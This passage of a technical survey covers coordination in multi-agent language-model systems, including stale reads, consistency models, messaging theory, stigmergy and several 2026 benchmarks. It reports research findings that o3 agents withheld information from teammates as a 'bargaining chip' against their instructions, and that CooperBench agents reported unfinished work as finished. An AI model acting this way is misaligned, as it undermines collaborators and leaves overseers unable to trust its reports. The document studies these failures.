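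Agents also act on outdated information. In *Global Coherence*, a single-author preprint from the company Tote AI, Heng (2026) changed facts during simulated customer-support calls for a phone company. In two tasks, a figure changed after the agent read it but before the agent used it. The agent acted on the old figure in all ten episodes, even when the harness checked each action against company policy. A harness that checked for changes to anything the agent had read prevented the error every time. The benchmark's own grader gave the policy-checked agents full marks, so a team can look reliable on a benchmark while making this mistake. In two other tasks, the agent reread the changed fact without prompting. Because Heng introduced the changes deliberately, the results don't show how often such errors occur in normal use.

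The problem can outlast a task if agents store memories. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that an old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks it as expired. They want each stored item to have a scope. This is a visibility relation for memories, since it specifies which users, tasks, tools or groups may use the item, and when.

### Borrowing from computer memory

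Processor designers have faced a similar problem for decades. Each processor keeps private copies of shared values in a cache, and a copy goes out of date when another processor changes the original. An agent's context resembles such a cache. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, propose borrowing memory-consistency models, which specify when, and in what order, one processor's writes become visible to the others. For agents, they distinguish the question of when and in what order others can see a write from the question of what a reader should do with conflicting or outdated versions.

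Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. Khan's paper has since supplied part of a definition. *S-Bus* takes another part from Bayou, an older storage system whose guarantees include "read your writes" and "monotonic reads". "Read your writes" means that an agent that has written 1 to the counter won't then get the earlier 0. With "monotonic reads", once an agent has seen one version, it never gets an older one.

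The counter can lose an increment even under a model as strict as sequential consistency, which requires the result to be the same as if all reads and writes had happened one at a time, with each agent's own operations in their original order. If two agents both read 0 and then both write 1, that order meets this requirement, because each read returned the latest value, but one increment is lost. Serializability prevents this by treating each agent's read and write as one unit.

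*Token Coherence* (2026) adapts MESI, a protocol that marks each cached copy as modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. The paper found that after every change to a document, every framework it examined sent the full new version to each agent that might need it, which is expensive. The proposal also limits how many reasoning steps an agent may take with an outdated copy. But even a one-step limit is too loose for the counter, because an agent can write the wrong value in one step.

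The analogy is weakest where agents draw conclusions from what they read. Replacing an outdated number in an agent's context doesn't correct a plan the agent has already based on it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord doesn't revise such plans, summaries or decisions.

### The observation-aliasing theorem

Heng's observation-aliasing theorem gives an exact condition for when good reasoning can make up for missing information. A rule that picks actions based on observations can always pick a valid one if and only if, for each observation, at least one action is valid in every state that produces it.

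A rule that uses only the observation must pick the same action in all states that look alike, so if the rule is always right, that action is valid in all of them. Conversely, if each group of look-alike states has a shared valid action, a rule can pick that action for each group and always be right.

Randomizing helps only to a limited extent. Suppose k states look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent chooses with the same probabilities in all k states. If pᵢ is its chance of choosing validly in state i, then

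p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ 1

because no action counts towards two of these chances. The smallest is therefore at most 1/k. An agent can guarantee exactly 1/k by listing one valid action for each state and picking from the list at random. It can do better if the valid actions partly overlap. If three look-alike states allow {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, no action is always valid, but a random choice among a, b and c works two times out of three in every state.

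Suppose agent 2 has read 0 and doesn't know whether agent 1 has written since. It should write 1 if the file still holds 0, and 2 if the file now holds 1. If it must write a number at once, its best guaranteed chance of being right is one half. But a write with a version check is harmless in either state. Heng likewise notes that the impossibility disappears when a cautious action is valid in all the states the agent can't tell apart. A designer can therefore sometimes solve the problem by giving agents a safer tool instead of more information.

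Discussion among the agents doesn't change the limit. Suppose two states give every agent the same observations, and each message depends only on what its sender has observed and on earlier messages. The first messages are then the same in both states, and so are all later messages and the final decision. If the agents use random numbers, the same argument applies for each possible set of numbers. Messages can combine what different agents have seen, which Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge, but they can't add a distinction that none of the agents observed. A tool call can add one, because its result is a new observation.

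The underlying idea predates Heng, who cites earlier work on perceptual aliasing in reinforcement learning, where different states look the same to a learner, and proofs that use indistinguishable situations to show what networks of computers cannot do. Heng's main additions are the condition in terms of valid actions and its application to teams and tools. Readers can check the proof, so the paper's preprint status matters more for its experiments.

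### Forty tasks with a hidden event

Heng's Study I illustrates the limit with 40 tasks, each a log of 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted and reapplied changes to a shared parameter. The model, gpt-6-sol, had to name the current version. Each task had two forms, one that showed the last event and one that hid it. The hidden event could have been any of three operations, each leading to a different current version, so the best guaranteed success rate was one third, or about 13 of 40.

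| Setup | Correct, event visible | Correct, event hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 |
| Planner and verifier | 40 | 13 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 40 | 13 of 39 |
| Tool that can't reveal the event | 40 | 13 |
| Tool that can read any event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 | 40 |

None of the setups that lacked the information did significantly better than one third. The score of 17 out of 40 at medium effort could easily be luck. The model's stated confidence also fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, which suggests that it was adjusting for having to guess.

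Heng built the tasks to meet the theorem's conditions, so the model's failure when the event was hidden isn't independent evidence for the theorem. The results with the event visible are more informative, since they show that the model could solve the tasks when it had the facts. The tasks also required an answer, while a real agent might be able to wait or ask.

A companion study by Heng tested two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 80 new tasks. Both solved all 80 when told the current version. Without that information, Opus solved 13 to 21, depending on the setup, and Haiku solved at most 6, while random guessing would solve about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku answered like an agent with a stale read, naming the version from before the hidden event. That answer was never correct because all three operations changed the version.

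### Choosing what to show

Showing every agent everything would avoid hidden distinctions, but it fills contexts and may expose private data. Heng proves that finding the smallest set of fields that separates all states with different valid actions is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. It is easier to find a set that separates these states but may not be the smallest. The procedure looks for two states that match on all the fields shown so far but allow different actions, adds the least burdensome field that tells them apart, and repeats until no such pair remains. It then removes any field that is no longer needed.

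Heng tested this on 200 simulated purchasing projects, without any language models. Each project had about twelve possible fields, and its rules changed two or three times. A checker that kept the original fields and rules accepted 3,961 invalid purchases. One given the new rules but only the original fields wrongly blocked 2,618 valid ones. Rerunning the procedure after each rule change eliminated both kinds of error, at 28% of the cost of showing every field. In 50 projects, the last rule depended on a purchasing freeze that none of the fields recorded, and the procedure correctly reported that no choice of fields would be enough.

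Information that is enough for a separate checker may not be enough to make the agents behave well. In another of Heng's studies, most teams exceeded a shared budget even when they could see how much they had already spent.

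## The view that agents should coordinate by sending messages

A designer who decides in advance what each agent may see has to guess what it will need. If the agents can send messages, they can work out what each one needs as they go. In the counter example, agent 1 knows exactly what agent 2 lacks. If it sends "I have written 1" before agent 2 writes, agent 2 can write 2 without the harness showing it anything else. Messages can also carry facts that aren't in the environment, such as what an agent plans to do next. Agent 2 can't learn from the file that agent 1 is about to change it.

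There is some evidence that this works for language models. In the function-writing experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the untrained pair did better when the main agent could see the helper's code.

### Models that contain messages

Agents can inform each other without messages. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give the example of two robots that have to meet. The robots may have agreed to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 in a certain spot, and at another place otherwise. Robot 2's position then works as a signal, which Goldman and Zilberstein call indirect communication. The robots may instead have agreed to choose the place by the weather, which both can see and neither controls. In direct, or explicit, communication, one robot sends the other a message to inform it.

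Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, give messages a place of their own in the model. Their COM-MTDP has the parts of a Dec-POMDP and adds:

- Σᵢ, the set of messages agent i can send.
- R_Σ(s, σ), the reward for sending the messages σ in state s. It is never positive, so it acts as a cost.
- A communication policy for each agent, which picks a message based on what the agent has observed and heard so far.

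The team's total reward in a step is R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ), where R_A is the ordinary reward for the joint action a. Each step runs as follows:

1. Every agent receives its observation.
2. Every agent picks a message.
3. Every agent receives all the messages.
4. Every agent picks an action.

Messages change what the agents know, but only actions change the world. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that all the agents know this.

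Goldman and Zilberstein's version, the Dec-POMDP-Com, also has a set of possible messages and a cost function for sending them. The cost can represent bandwidth, the risk of revealing information to a competitor, or the work of composing the message. For language-model agents, it is mostly tokens and steps.

### Free messages, and messages as ordinary actions

Pynadath and Tambe prove that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward and a message can contain a whole observation, agents can't do better than to report everything they observe at every step. Suppose a team uses some other scheme, in which agents sometimes keep quiet or even lie. If every agent instead reports everything, each can work out which messages that scheme would have produced and act as it would have acted on them, so the team earns at least as much reward.

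When every agent reports everything it observes, the problem becomes a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP), and its complexity drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent. When messages may carry a penalty, the problem remains NEXP-complete.

Goldman and Zilberstein also find that exchanging observations is enough for optimal control, so in theory agents never need to discuss their plans. That result assumes the agents worked out their policies together beforehand. Two language-model agents that start working on the same files usually haven't, so they can learn something from a message about intentions that they wouldn't learn from any observation.

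The other formal result is that a modeller can rewrite a COM-MTDP as a Dec-POMDP, whose notation has no separate messages. As the defenders of the joint model point out, sending a message can be an ordinary action and receiving one an ordinary observation. The modeller splits each step in two. In the first half, the agents' actions are their messages, the world stays the same, and the observation function Z delivers the messages. In the second half, the actions have their usual effects. The state records which half it is, and the reward function includes the message costs. A ten-step COM-MTDP therefore becomes a twenty-step Dec-POMDP.

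Messages therefore add nothing to what a Dec-POMDP can express. Pynadath and Tambe still keep them separate to study the effect of communication on its own. For example, the result about free communication would be hard to state in a model that didn't distinguish messages from other actions.

### When a message is worth its cost

A team should send a message when the expected gain from the better joint action exceeds the cost. Let x be something the sender knows, a the receiver's action, and Q(a, x) the reward the team can then expect. If the receiver learns x, the team gains

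Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ Q(a, x) − maxₐ Σₓ P(x) · Q(a, x)

In the first term, the receiver chooses the best action for each x, while in the second it must choose the same action for every x.

Suppose agent 2 has read 0 and can't read again before it writes. With probability 0.3, agent 1 has completed its increment in the meantime, so agent 2 should write 2. With probability 0.7, agent 1 hasn't started and will read the file later, so agent 2 should write 1. The reward is 1 if the file ends at 2. Without a message, agent 2 does best to write 1, and succeeds 70% of the time. If agent 1 always tells agent 2 which case holds, agent 2 always succeeds. Messages therefore raise the expected reward by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so sending one in every run is worthwhile if each message reduces the reward by less than 0.3.

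The team can do better by agreeing that agent 1 speaks only if it has finished. Silence then means that agent 1 hasn't started. The gain is still 0.3, but the team incurs the penalty for sending a message in only 30% of runs, so the arrangement is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 1 per message. Both agents must know the rule, and the channel must not lose messages. If one message in ten is lost, agent 2 misreads the silence in 3% of runs, the gain falls to 0.27, and the highest acceptable penalty per message falls to 0.9.

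Agents can also send too many messages. Pynadath and Tambe encoded STEAM, an existing set of rules for teamwork, in their model and found that STEAM agents tended to send unnecessary messages in a wide range of tasks. In an earlier study, STEAM agents had communicated badly in one case, which was treated as an anomaly.

### Chances to communicate that come at random

Agents can't always choose when to send messages. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) consider aircraft and boats that carry patients to hospitals while jamming interrupts their radios. In their model, the SDec-POMDP, each agent has a timer τᵢ, the random time until it can next share information. When the timer is zero, the agent adds what it has done and seen to a common blackboard, reads the others' entries, and follows a policy for the connected group. Otherwise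 it acts on its own memory.

The timer can depend on the state and the agents' actions, so an aircraft might take a longer route to regain contact. Al-Husseini and colleagues contrast this with earlier models of costly, delayed or unreliable channels, where an agent's actions don't affect its later chances to communicate.

For small problems, they computed the best policy exactly. The table shows the team's expected total reward.

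| Task | Steps | No communication | Communication at random times | Full communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger (choosing a safe door) | 8 | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Medical evacuation | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

Communication helped a great deal in the tiger problem but very little in firefighting. In the evacuation, it made almost no difference when the deadline was six steps, but with a deadline of seven, even occasional contact nearly doubled the reward.

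Al-Husseini and colleagues describe their model as equivalent to the Dec-POMDP, the Dec-POMDP-Com and the MPOMDP. It is safer to call the MPOMDP the special case of their model in which every agent can share at every step. The two can hardly be interchangeable, since the paper's own results show that a team with full communication can get a higher reward on the same task than one without it.

### The coordinated-attack problem

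Agents that can communicate at any time may still be unable to agree if messages can get lost. The standard example is the coordinated-attack problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* traces to Gray in 1978. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

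General A sends a messenger to General B to propose an attack at dawn. If the messenger arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it and so won't risk attacking. B therefore sends a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

No protocol can solve this. If one did, there would be a run in which the generals attack after the fewest messages have arrived. If the enemy had captured the last messenger who got through in that run, the general who sent him would notice no difference and would still attack. Under the protocol, neither general ever attacks alone, so the other would attack too. But then they would attack after fewer messages, which contradicts the choice of run. The argument fails only if they attack when no messages arrive at all, which the problem rules out because they have no plan to begin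 with.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. They prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. But if delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives a related theorem that if there is no limit on how long a message may take, it can never become common knowledge that a message has arrived, even if every message does arrive. Asynchronous language-model agents are in a similar position, since a message may wait for minutes while its recipient finishes a long stretch of reasoning.

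Most practical tasks need less than common knowledge. If a rare failure is acceptable, the generals can send more messengers. Suppose each gets through with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If A attacks in any case and B attacks if any messenger arrives, one messenger gives a 10% chance that A attacks alone, and three reduce it to 0.1%. Asking for a confirmation helps much less. If B attacks on receiving one messenger and A attacks only if B's confirmation gets back, they attack together 81% of the time and B attacks alone 9% of the time, so the confirmation mostly moves the risk of attacking alone from A to B.

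Many tasks also don't require simultaneous action. In the example with the counter, agent 2 can wait for a message that agent 1 has finished, and agent 1 can resend the message until it gets a reply. Agent 2 only has to know that agent 1 is done, whether or not agent 1 knows that it knows. Lost messages can delay agent 2 without causing it to write the wrong number.

### Sending information and acting on it

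Language-model agents usually have a channel that delivers every message, but a delivered message can still have no effect. We can therefore distinguish signalling from listening. Agent 1 signals if its messages depend on what it knows, so that P(m | h₁) differs between histories. Agent 2 listens if its actions depend on the message, so that π₂(a₂ | h₂, m) differs between messages.

Signalling and listening can each occur without the other. If agent 1 reports its write and agent 2 writes 1 anyway, agent 1 has signalled but agent 2 hasn't listened. If agent 2 always waits for the word "done" and agent 1 sends it at random, agent 2 listens to messages that carry no information.

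Observers can easily mistake signalling for successful communication. Suppose a user tells one agent to edit the top half of a file and another to edit the bottom half, and each agent tells the other its assignment. Their messages will match their behaviour, even though the user's instructions, not the messages, caused it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) cites *On the pitfalls of measuring emergent communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) for the point that such correlations can mislead. A better test is to change the message, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the receiver acts differently.

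### Pairs of programmers with a chat channel

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) switched the whole message channel on and off in *CooperBench*, a benchmark of 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves adding two features to the same code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and human programmers wrote a joint solution for each set of features to ensure they are compatible. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

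Each agent gets one feature to add and a private copy of the code. It can't see its partner's feature or edits, but it can send messages at any time, which appear in the partner's context at the partner's next step. When both agents have finished, the evaluation software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. If a standard merge fails, the software tries keeping both sides of each conflict. If that also fails, it uses a small model trained to fix trivial clashes. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

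The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the single-agent figures calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | One agent | Pair with chat | Pair without chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 27 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Khatua and colleagues report in one part of their paper that working in pairs reduces success by 30%, and in another that it does so by around 50%. Across all five models, single agents succeeded 1,039 times and pairs 558 times, which is 46% fewer. The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. In a small follow-up with 46 easier tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

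The chat channel barely affected success, although the agents spent up to 20% of their steps on it. The agents did act on the messages to some extent, and with a standard merge alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20% of tasks with chat and 14% without. When the software also kept both sides of each conflict, both rates rose to about 27%. The messages had mostly prevented conflicts that a simple merge rule could fix.

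Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs, and pairs without conflicts mentioned more line numbers. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use. The prompt may have contributed to this. Its instructions were that agents must prevent merge conflicts and should coordinate line by line, with much less about making the two designs fit together.

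To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One announced a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as finished, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down, for example when an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

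Failures to listen are the largest group. Broken promises are a different problem, because an agent that believes a false report is worse off for having listened. The partner in that example couldn't check the claim because it had no access to the other copy of the code. Successful pairs tended to make specific commitments that both sides confirmed, such as which lines each agent would edit.

The comparison may understate how well messages work, because the pairs had to work in separate copies and the single agents didn't. The version of the paper for the COLM conference in October 2026 partly answers this objection. There, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair roughly half the time. Messages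 can therefore be enough for these tasks, but the agents didn't use them well enough.

### When helping costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues designed a game without most of the difficulties that programmers face. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them at the start. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent loses nothing by asking for a piece or sending one, because the sender keeps its own copy. All agents have instructions to maximize the group's total revenue, but an agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits.

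The best approach is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit finished tasks at once. A program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, and the agents decided whether to fulfill them. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents decided what to ask for and when to submit. The table shows results for six of the eight models, as percentages of the program's score.

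| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sending automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini know how to play but withhold information. The evidence is good for o3. Its agents discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agents never wrote such notes.

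The evidence that o3-mini's agents withheld pieces is weaker. In the normal game, they sent pieces in response to about 95% of requests. When software made the requests for them, they completed only a third as many tasks. Withholding alone doesn't explain this drop. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the number of requests.

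The study also found no link between a model's general ability and its score (r = 0.16), but with only eight models, it could have missed a fairly strong one. The models in both studies date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Small changes helped some models a lot. Paying the sender a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece raised o3 from 17% of the program's score to about 49%. Adding the three-part approach to the prompt raised GPT-5-mini from 39% to about 77%. Hiding the other agents' revenues more than doubled the number of tasks GPT-4.1-mini completed, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer. Yadav and colleagues suggest that Claude had relied on the public information to coordinate. But this change also deleted the agents' own notes from earlier rounds, which could explain the drop equally well.

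## The view that agents should coordinate through the shared environment

The paired programmers in Khatua and colleagues' study couldn't check each other's reports, because each worked in a separate copy of the code. In a shared copy, either could have opened the file and looked. Supporters of environment-mediated coordination argue that agents that can see each other's work in a shared environment may not need to report it.

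### How termites build a nest

The idea comes from biology, where the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" for it in 1959. According to Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999), he wanted to explain the paradox that social insects work as if they were alone, yet their work looks coordinated.

Grassé watched termites repair their nest. At first they wandered and dropped mud more or less at random. The first heaps attracted more termites, which added mud, and some heaps grew into pillars. Heylighen's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (2016) gives the general principle that work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates more work by the same agent or by others. No termite needs a plan or a leader. Eric Bonabeau, in a call for papers reprinted in *Definitions of stigmergy*, attributes the coordination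 mainly to the nest. An arrangement of mud triggers an action, which changes the arrangement and so triggers the next action.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau distinguish two forms of stigmergy. In quantitative stigmergy, a stronger trace makes the same response more likely, as with the heaps of mud. In qualitative stigmergy, different traces trigger different responses. For example, a wasp may start a new cell where two walls of the comb already meet and do something else where there is only one wall.

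Software teams can work the same way. Any agent that runs a failing test learns which function needs work, and once the test passes, later agents move on to something else. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo et al., 2000) lists applications in network routing, dividing tasks among robots, and optimization.

In *Stigmergy*, an essay for general readers, Heylighen has since compared the concept's current standing to that of natural selection before people recognised its importance. The termite example alone doesn't justify so broad a claim. Termites respond to mud in ways that suit nest building, but a language model with an ordinary prompt may never leave a trace, or may not look for one at the right time.

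### Linda's tuple space

Computer scientists developed a version of the idea in which programs coordinate through a shared store. Gelernter (1985), in *Generative Communication in Linda*, describes a programming language whose programs communicate through a "tuple space". A tuple is a short list of values that begins with a name, such as ("counter", 0). There are three operations:

- out adds a tuple to the space, and the program that added it carries on at once.
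- in finds a tuple that matches a pattern and removes it. If there is none, the program waits until one appears.
- read does the same as in but leaves the tuple where it is.

In Linda, a program can send a tuple without naming a receiver, and the receiver doesn't need to know who sent it. The two programs don't have to run at the same time, because a tuple stays in the shared space until some program removes it. Carriero and Gelernter (1989), in *Linda in Context*, add that Linda doesn't depend on how the programs compute their results. That would suit a team whose agents use different language models.

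With a tuple space, two agents can each add one to the counter without losing an increment, even if they exchange no messages and don't know about each other. Each agent removes ("counter", x) and then adds ("counter", x + 1). Linda guarantees that only one program can remove a given tuple, so if agent 1 removes ("counter", 0), agent 2 has to wait until agent 1 adds ("counter", 1). Agent 2 then removes that tuple and adds ("counter", 2).

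The ordinary file in the earlier version of the example is also a shared environment, and it lost an increment. The improvement comes from the `in` operation, which removes the tuple and so acts as a lock until a tuple is put back. As with other locks, agent 2 has to wait while agent 1 thinks, and if agent 1 crashes before it puts a tuple back, agent 2 waits forever.

Linda leaves some of the four questions open. Gelernter's definition doesn't determine which tuple a program gets when several match its pattern. PyPy's *Linda*, a short wiki page, reports that Busi, Gorrieri and Zavattaro found that the original definition also doesn't make clear whether a program may continue before others can see the tuple it has added. A designer who chooses a shared store therefore still has to specify its visibility relation and conflict semantics.

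### Actions that both work and signal

A tuple exists to carry information, but an action that does useful work can carry information too. Hans Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) contains the classic example. It has two controllers, each of which acts once:

1. Chance draws a number x₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁. This costs k²u₁².
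3. Controller 2 sees x₁ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts u₂ at no cost.
4. The team pays the square of what is left, (x₁ − u₂)².

The goal is to minimize the expected total, E[k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²]. Let σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2 must rely on its noisy reading, and the expected total is 25/26, or about 0.96. If controller 1 reduces the number to zero, the expected total is 0.04 · 25 = 1. The best rule that makes each controller's action proportional to its observation gives an expected total of 0.96.

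Controller 1 can do much better by moving x₀ to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average squared move is 50 − 50·√(2/π), or about 10.1, which adds 0.404 to the cost. Controller 2 then gets a reading near 5 or −5. The noise is small compared with the gap between these values, so Controller 2 can almost always identify the right one and remove nearly all of it. The total cost is about 0.40, less than half that of the best proportional rule.

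The move helps mainly because controller 2 can read the result, and it does little to bring the number closer to zero. Proportional rules are optimal for a single controller that remembers everything it has seen, when costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. Witsenhausen showed that this fails once a second controller has to act without knowing what the first one saw. He proved that a best rule exists but didn't find it, and later numerical searches have found rules that lower the cost to about 0.17.

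Signalling through the state also has a cost in this example. If controller 1 could send x₀ in a free message, it would leave the number unchanged, controller 2 would subtract exactly x₀, and the cost would be zero. The example therefore supports using the environment when messages are unavailable or costly.

In some tasks, agents can signal through their actions with little loss of performance. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, trained a simulated aircraft to stay near a target while an observer estimated its position and velocity from its steering commands alone. An aircraft that circles the target at a constant bank angle does the task well but reveals almost nothing, because its command is the same at every point on the circle. When the training also rewarded the observer's accuracy, the aircraft learned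 to fly in a way that made its position and velocity easier to estimate, and it followed the target nearly as well. However, the observer knew the aircraft's policy in advance, whereas agents that meet for the first time in a shared folder don't know each other's policies.

### Messages and traces compared

Messages and traces differ in several ways that matter to a designer.

| | Message | Trace in the environment |
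| --- | --- | --- |
| Addressee | The sender picks who receives it | Anyone who can see that part of the environment |
| Persistence | Stays in the recipient's context, even if it goes out of date | Stays until someone changes or removes it |
| Authorship | Usually known | Unknown, unless the harness records it |
| Timing | Arrives when the harness next builds the recipient's context | Arrives when an agent looks |
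| Second look | Not needed | Needed if the agent looked before the trace appeared |
| Overwriting | A later message leaves earlier ones intact | A later write can erase an earlier one |
| Effect on the task | Uses tokens and steps | May also change the work itself |

Traces work better than messages when agents need to know the current state of the work. If one agent tells another that a test passes, the claim may be false or out of date, but the second agent can run the test to check. Inspecting the environment also gives agents a new observation, which can reveal a fact that, by Heng's observation-aliasing theorem, no discussion among them could supply.

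Messages are better for sharing intentions, which the environment doesn't show until an agent acts on them. In the counter example, if agent 1 wrote "I am about to add one" in counter.txt, the file would no longer hold a number. Agent 1 would have to leave the note elsewhere in the environment, and agent 2 would have to know where to look.

Many systems combine traces and messages. In CoAgent, a change to something an agent has read is a trace that triggers a message to that agent, so the agent doesn't have to check for changes itself. STORM's engineers leave one another messages as comments in the code, next to the work they describe. The Sonnet team scored lower without these comments, which is some of the best evidence that traces can help teams of language models.

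### A store that nobody described as shared

The designers of those systems intended the agents to share information. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would coordinate through a shared store if nobody told them that it was shared, or even that other agents existed.

Each run has four agents, all copies of one model. Two get the halves of one calculation, and the other two get unrelated arithmetic problems they can solve alone. In one run, the pair had these tasks:

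- One agent had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report C_A times C_B.
- The other had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and report the same product.

The first agent can compute C_B, which is 34, but not C_A, and the second can compute C_A, which is 39, but not C_B. Each needs the other's result to reach the answer, 1326.

An agent has at most 20 steps, and at each one it can list the names of the entries in the store, read an entry, write an entry, or submit its answer. Entries don't show who wrote them. The prompt describes the store as part of the agent's own workspace, meant to save it from repeating intermediate work. The prompt also tells the agent to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting".

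With GPT-6 Astra, that run went as follows:

1. All four agents list the store and find it empty.
2. Each writes its own result. The pair use the names C_A and C_B from their tasks. The other two both use the name eighth_term, so the second one's 77 replaces the first one's 52.
3. The agents of the pair list the store again and see both names.
4. Each reads the value it lacks.
5. Both list the store once more and then submit 1326.

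One of the other two agents had written 52 to eighth_term but read back 77. It decided that the stored value was wrong and submitted 52, which was correct.

A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the environment from a written description, without access to the original code or results. The table gives the results for all nine models. "Joint success" means both agents in a pair submitted the right answer. The first three columns of results come from the original version, and the last comes from the rebuilt version with the same prompts. Totals below 50 exclude runs spoiled by technical errors or unreadable replies.

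| Model | Pair wrote to the store | Some agent read another's entry | Joint success | Joint success, rebuilt version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | Too few valid runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
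| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote down intermediate results. In the original version, at least one agent looked in the store in 533 of 534 runs. Across both versions, an agent that listed the store's contents saw another agent's entry in 501 runs, and a read followed in 493 of them. Sonnet and Gemini agents usually found nothing because their partners had written nothing. The differences in coordination don't follow the models' general strength. Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, coordinated far more often than Sonnet, and OpenAI's smallest model coordinated more often than any of Google's.

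### Removing the sharing and the second look

Both researchers then ran follow-up tests with designs fixed in advance. In one, each agent had a private store but the same prompt and operations. GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 to none in the original version, and from 47 of 50 to none in the rebuilt one. The agents could hardly have succeeded without sharing, since neither could compute its partner's half, but the test confirms that they had no other route to the answer, such as a leak through the prompt. With private stores, the agents also performed more store operations, repeatedly looking for an entry that never arrived.

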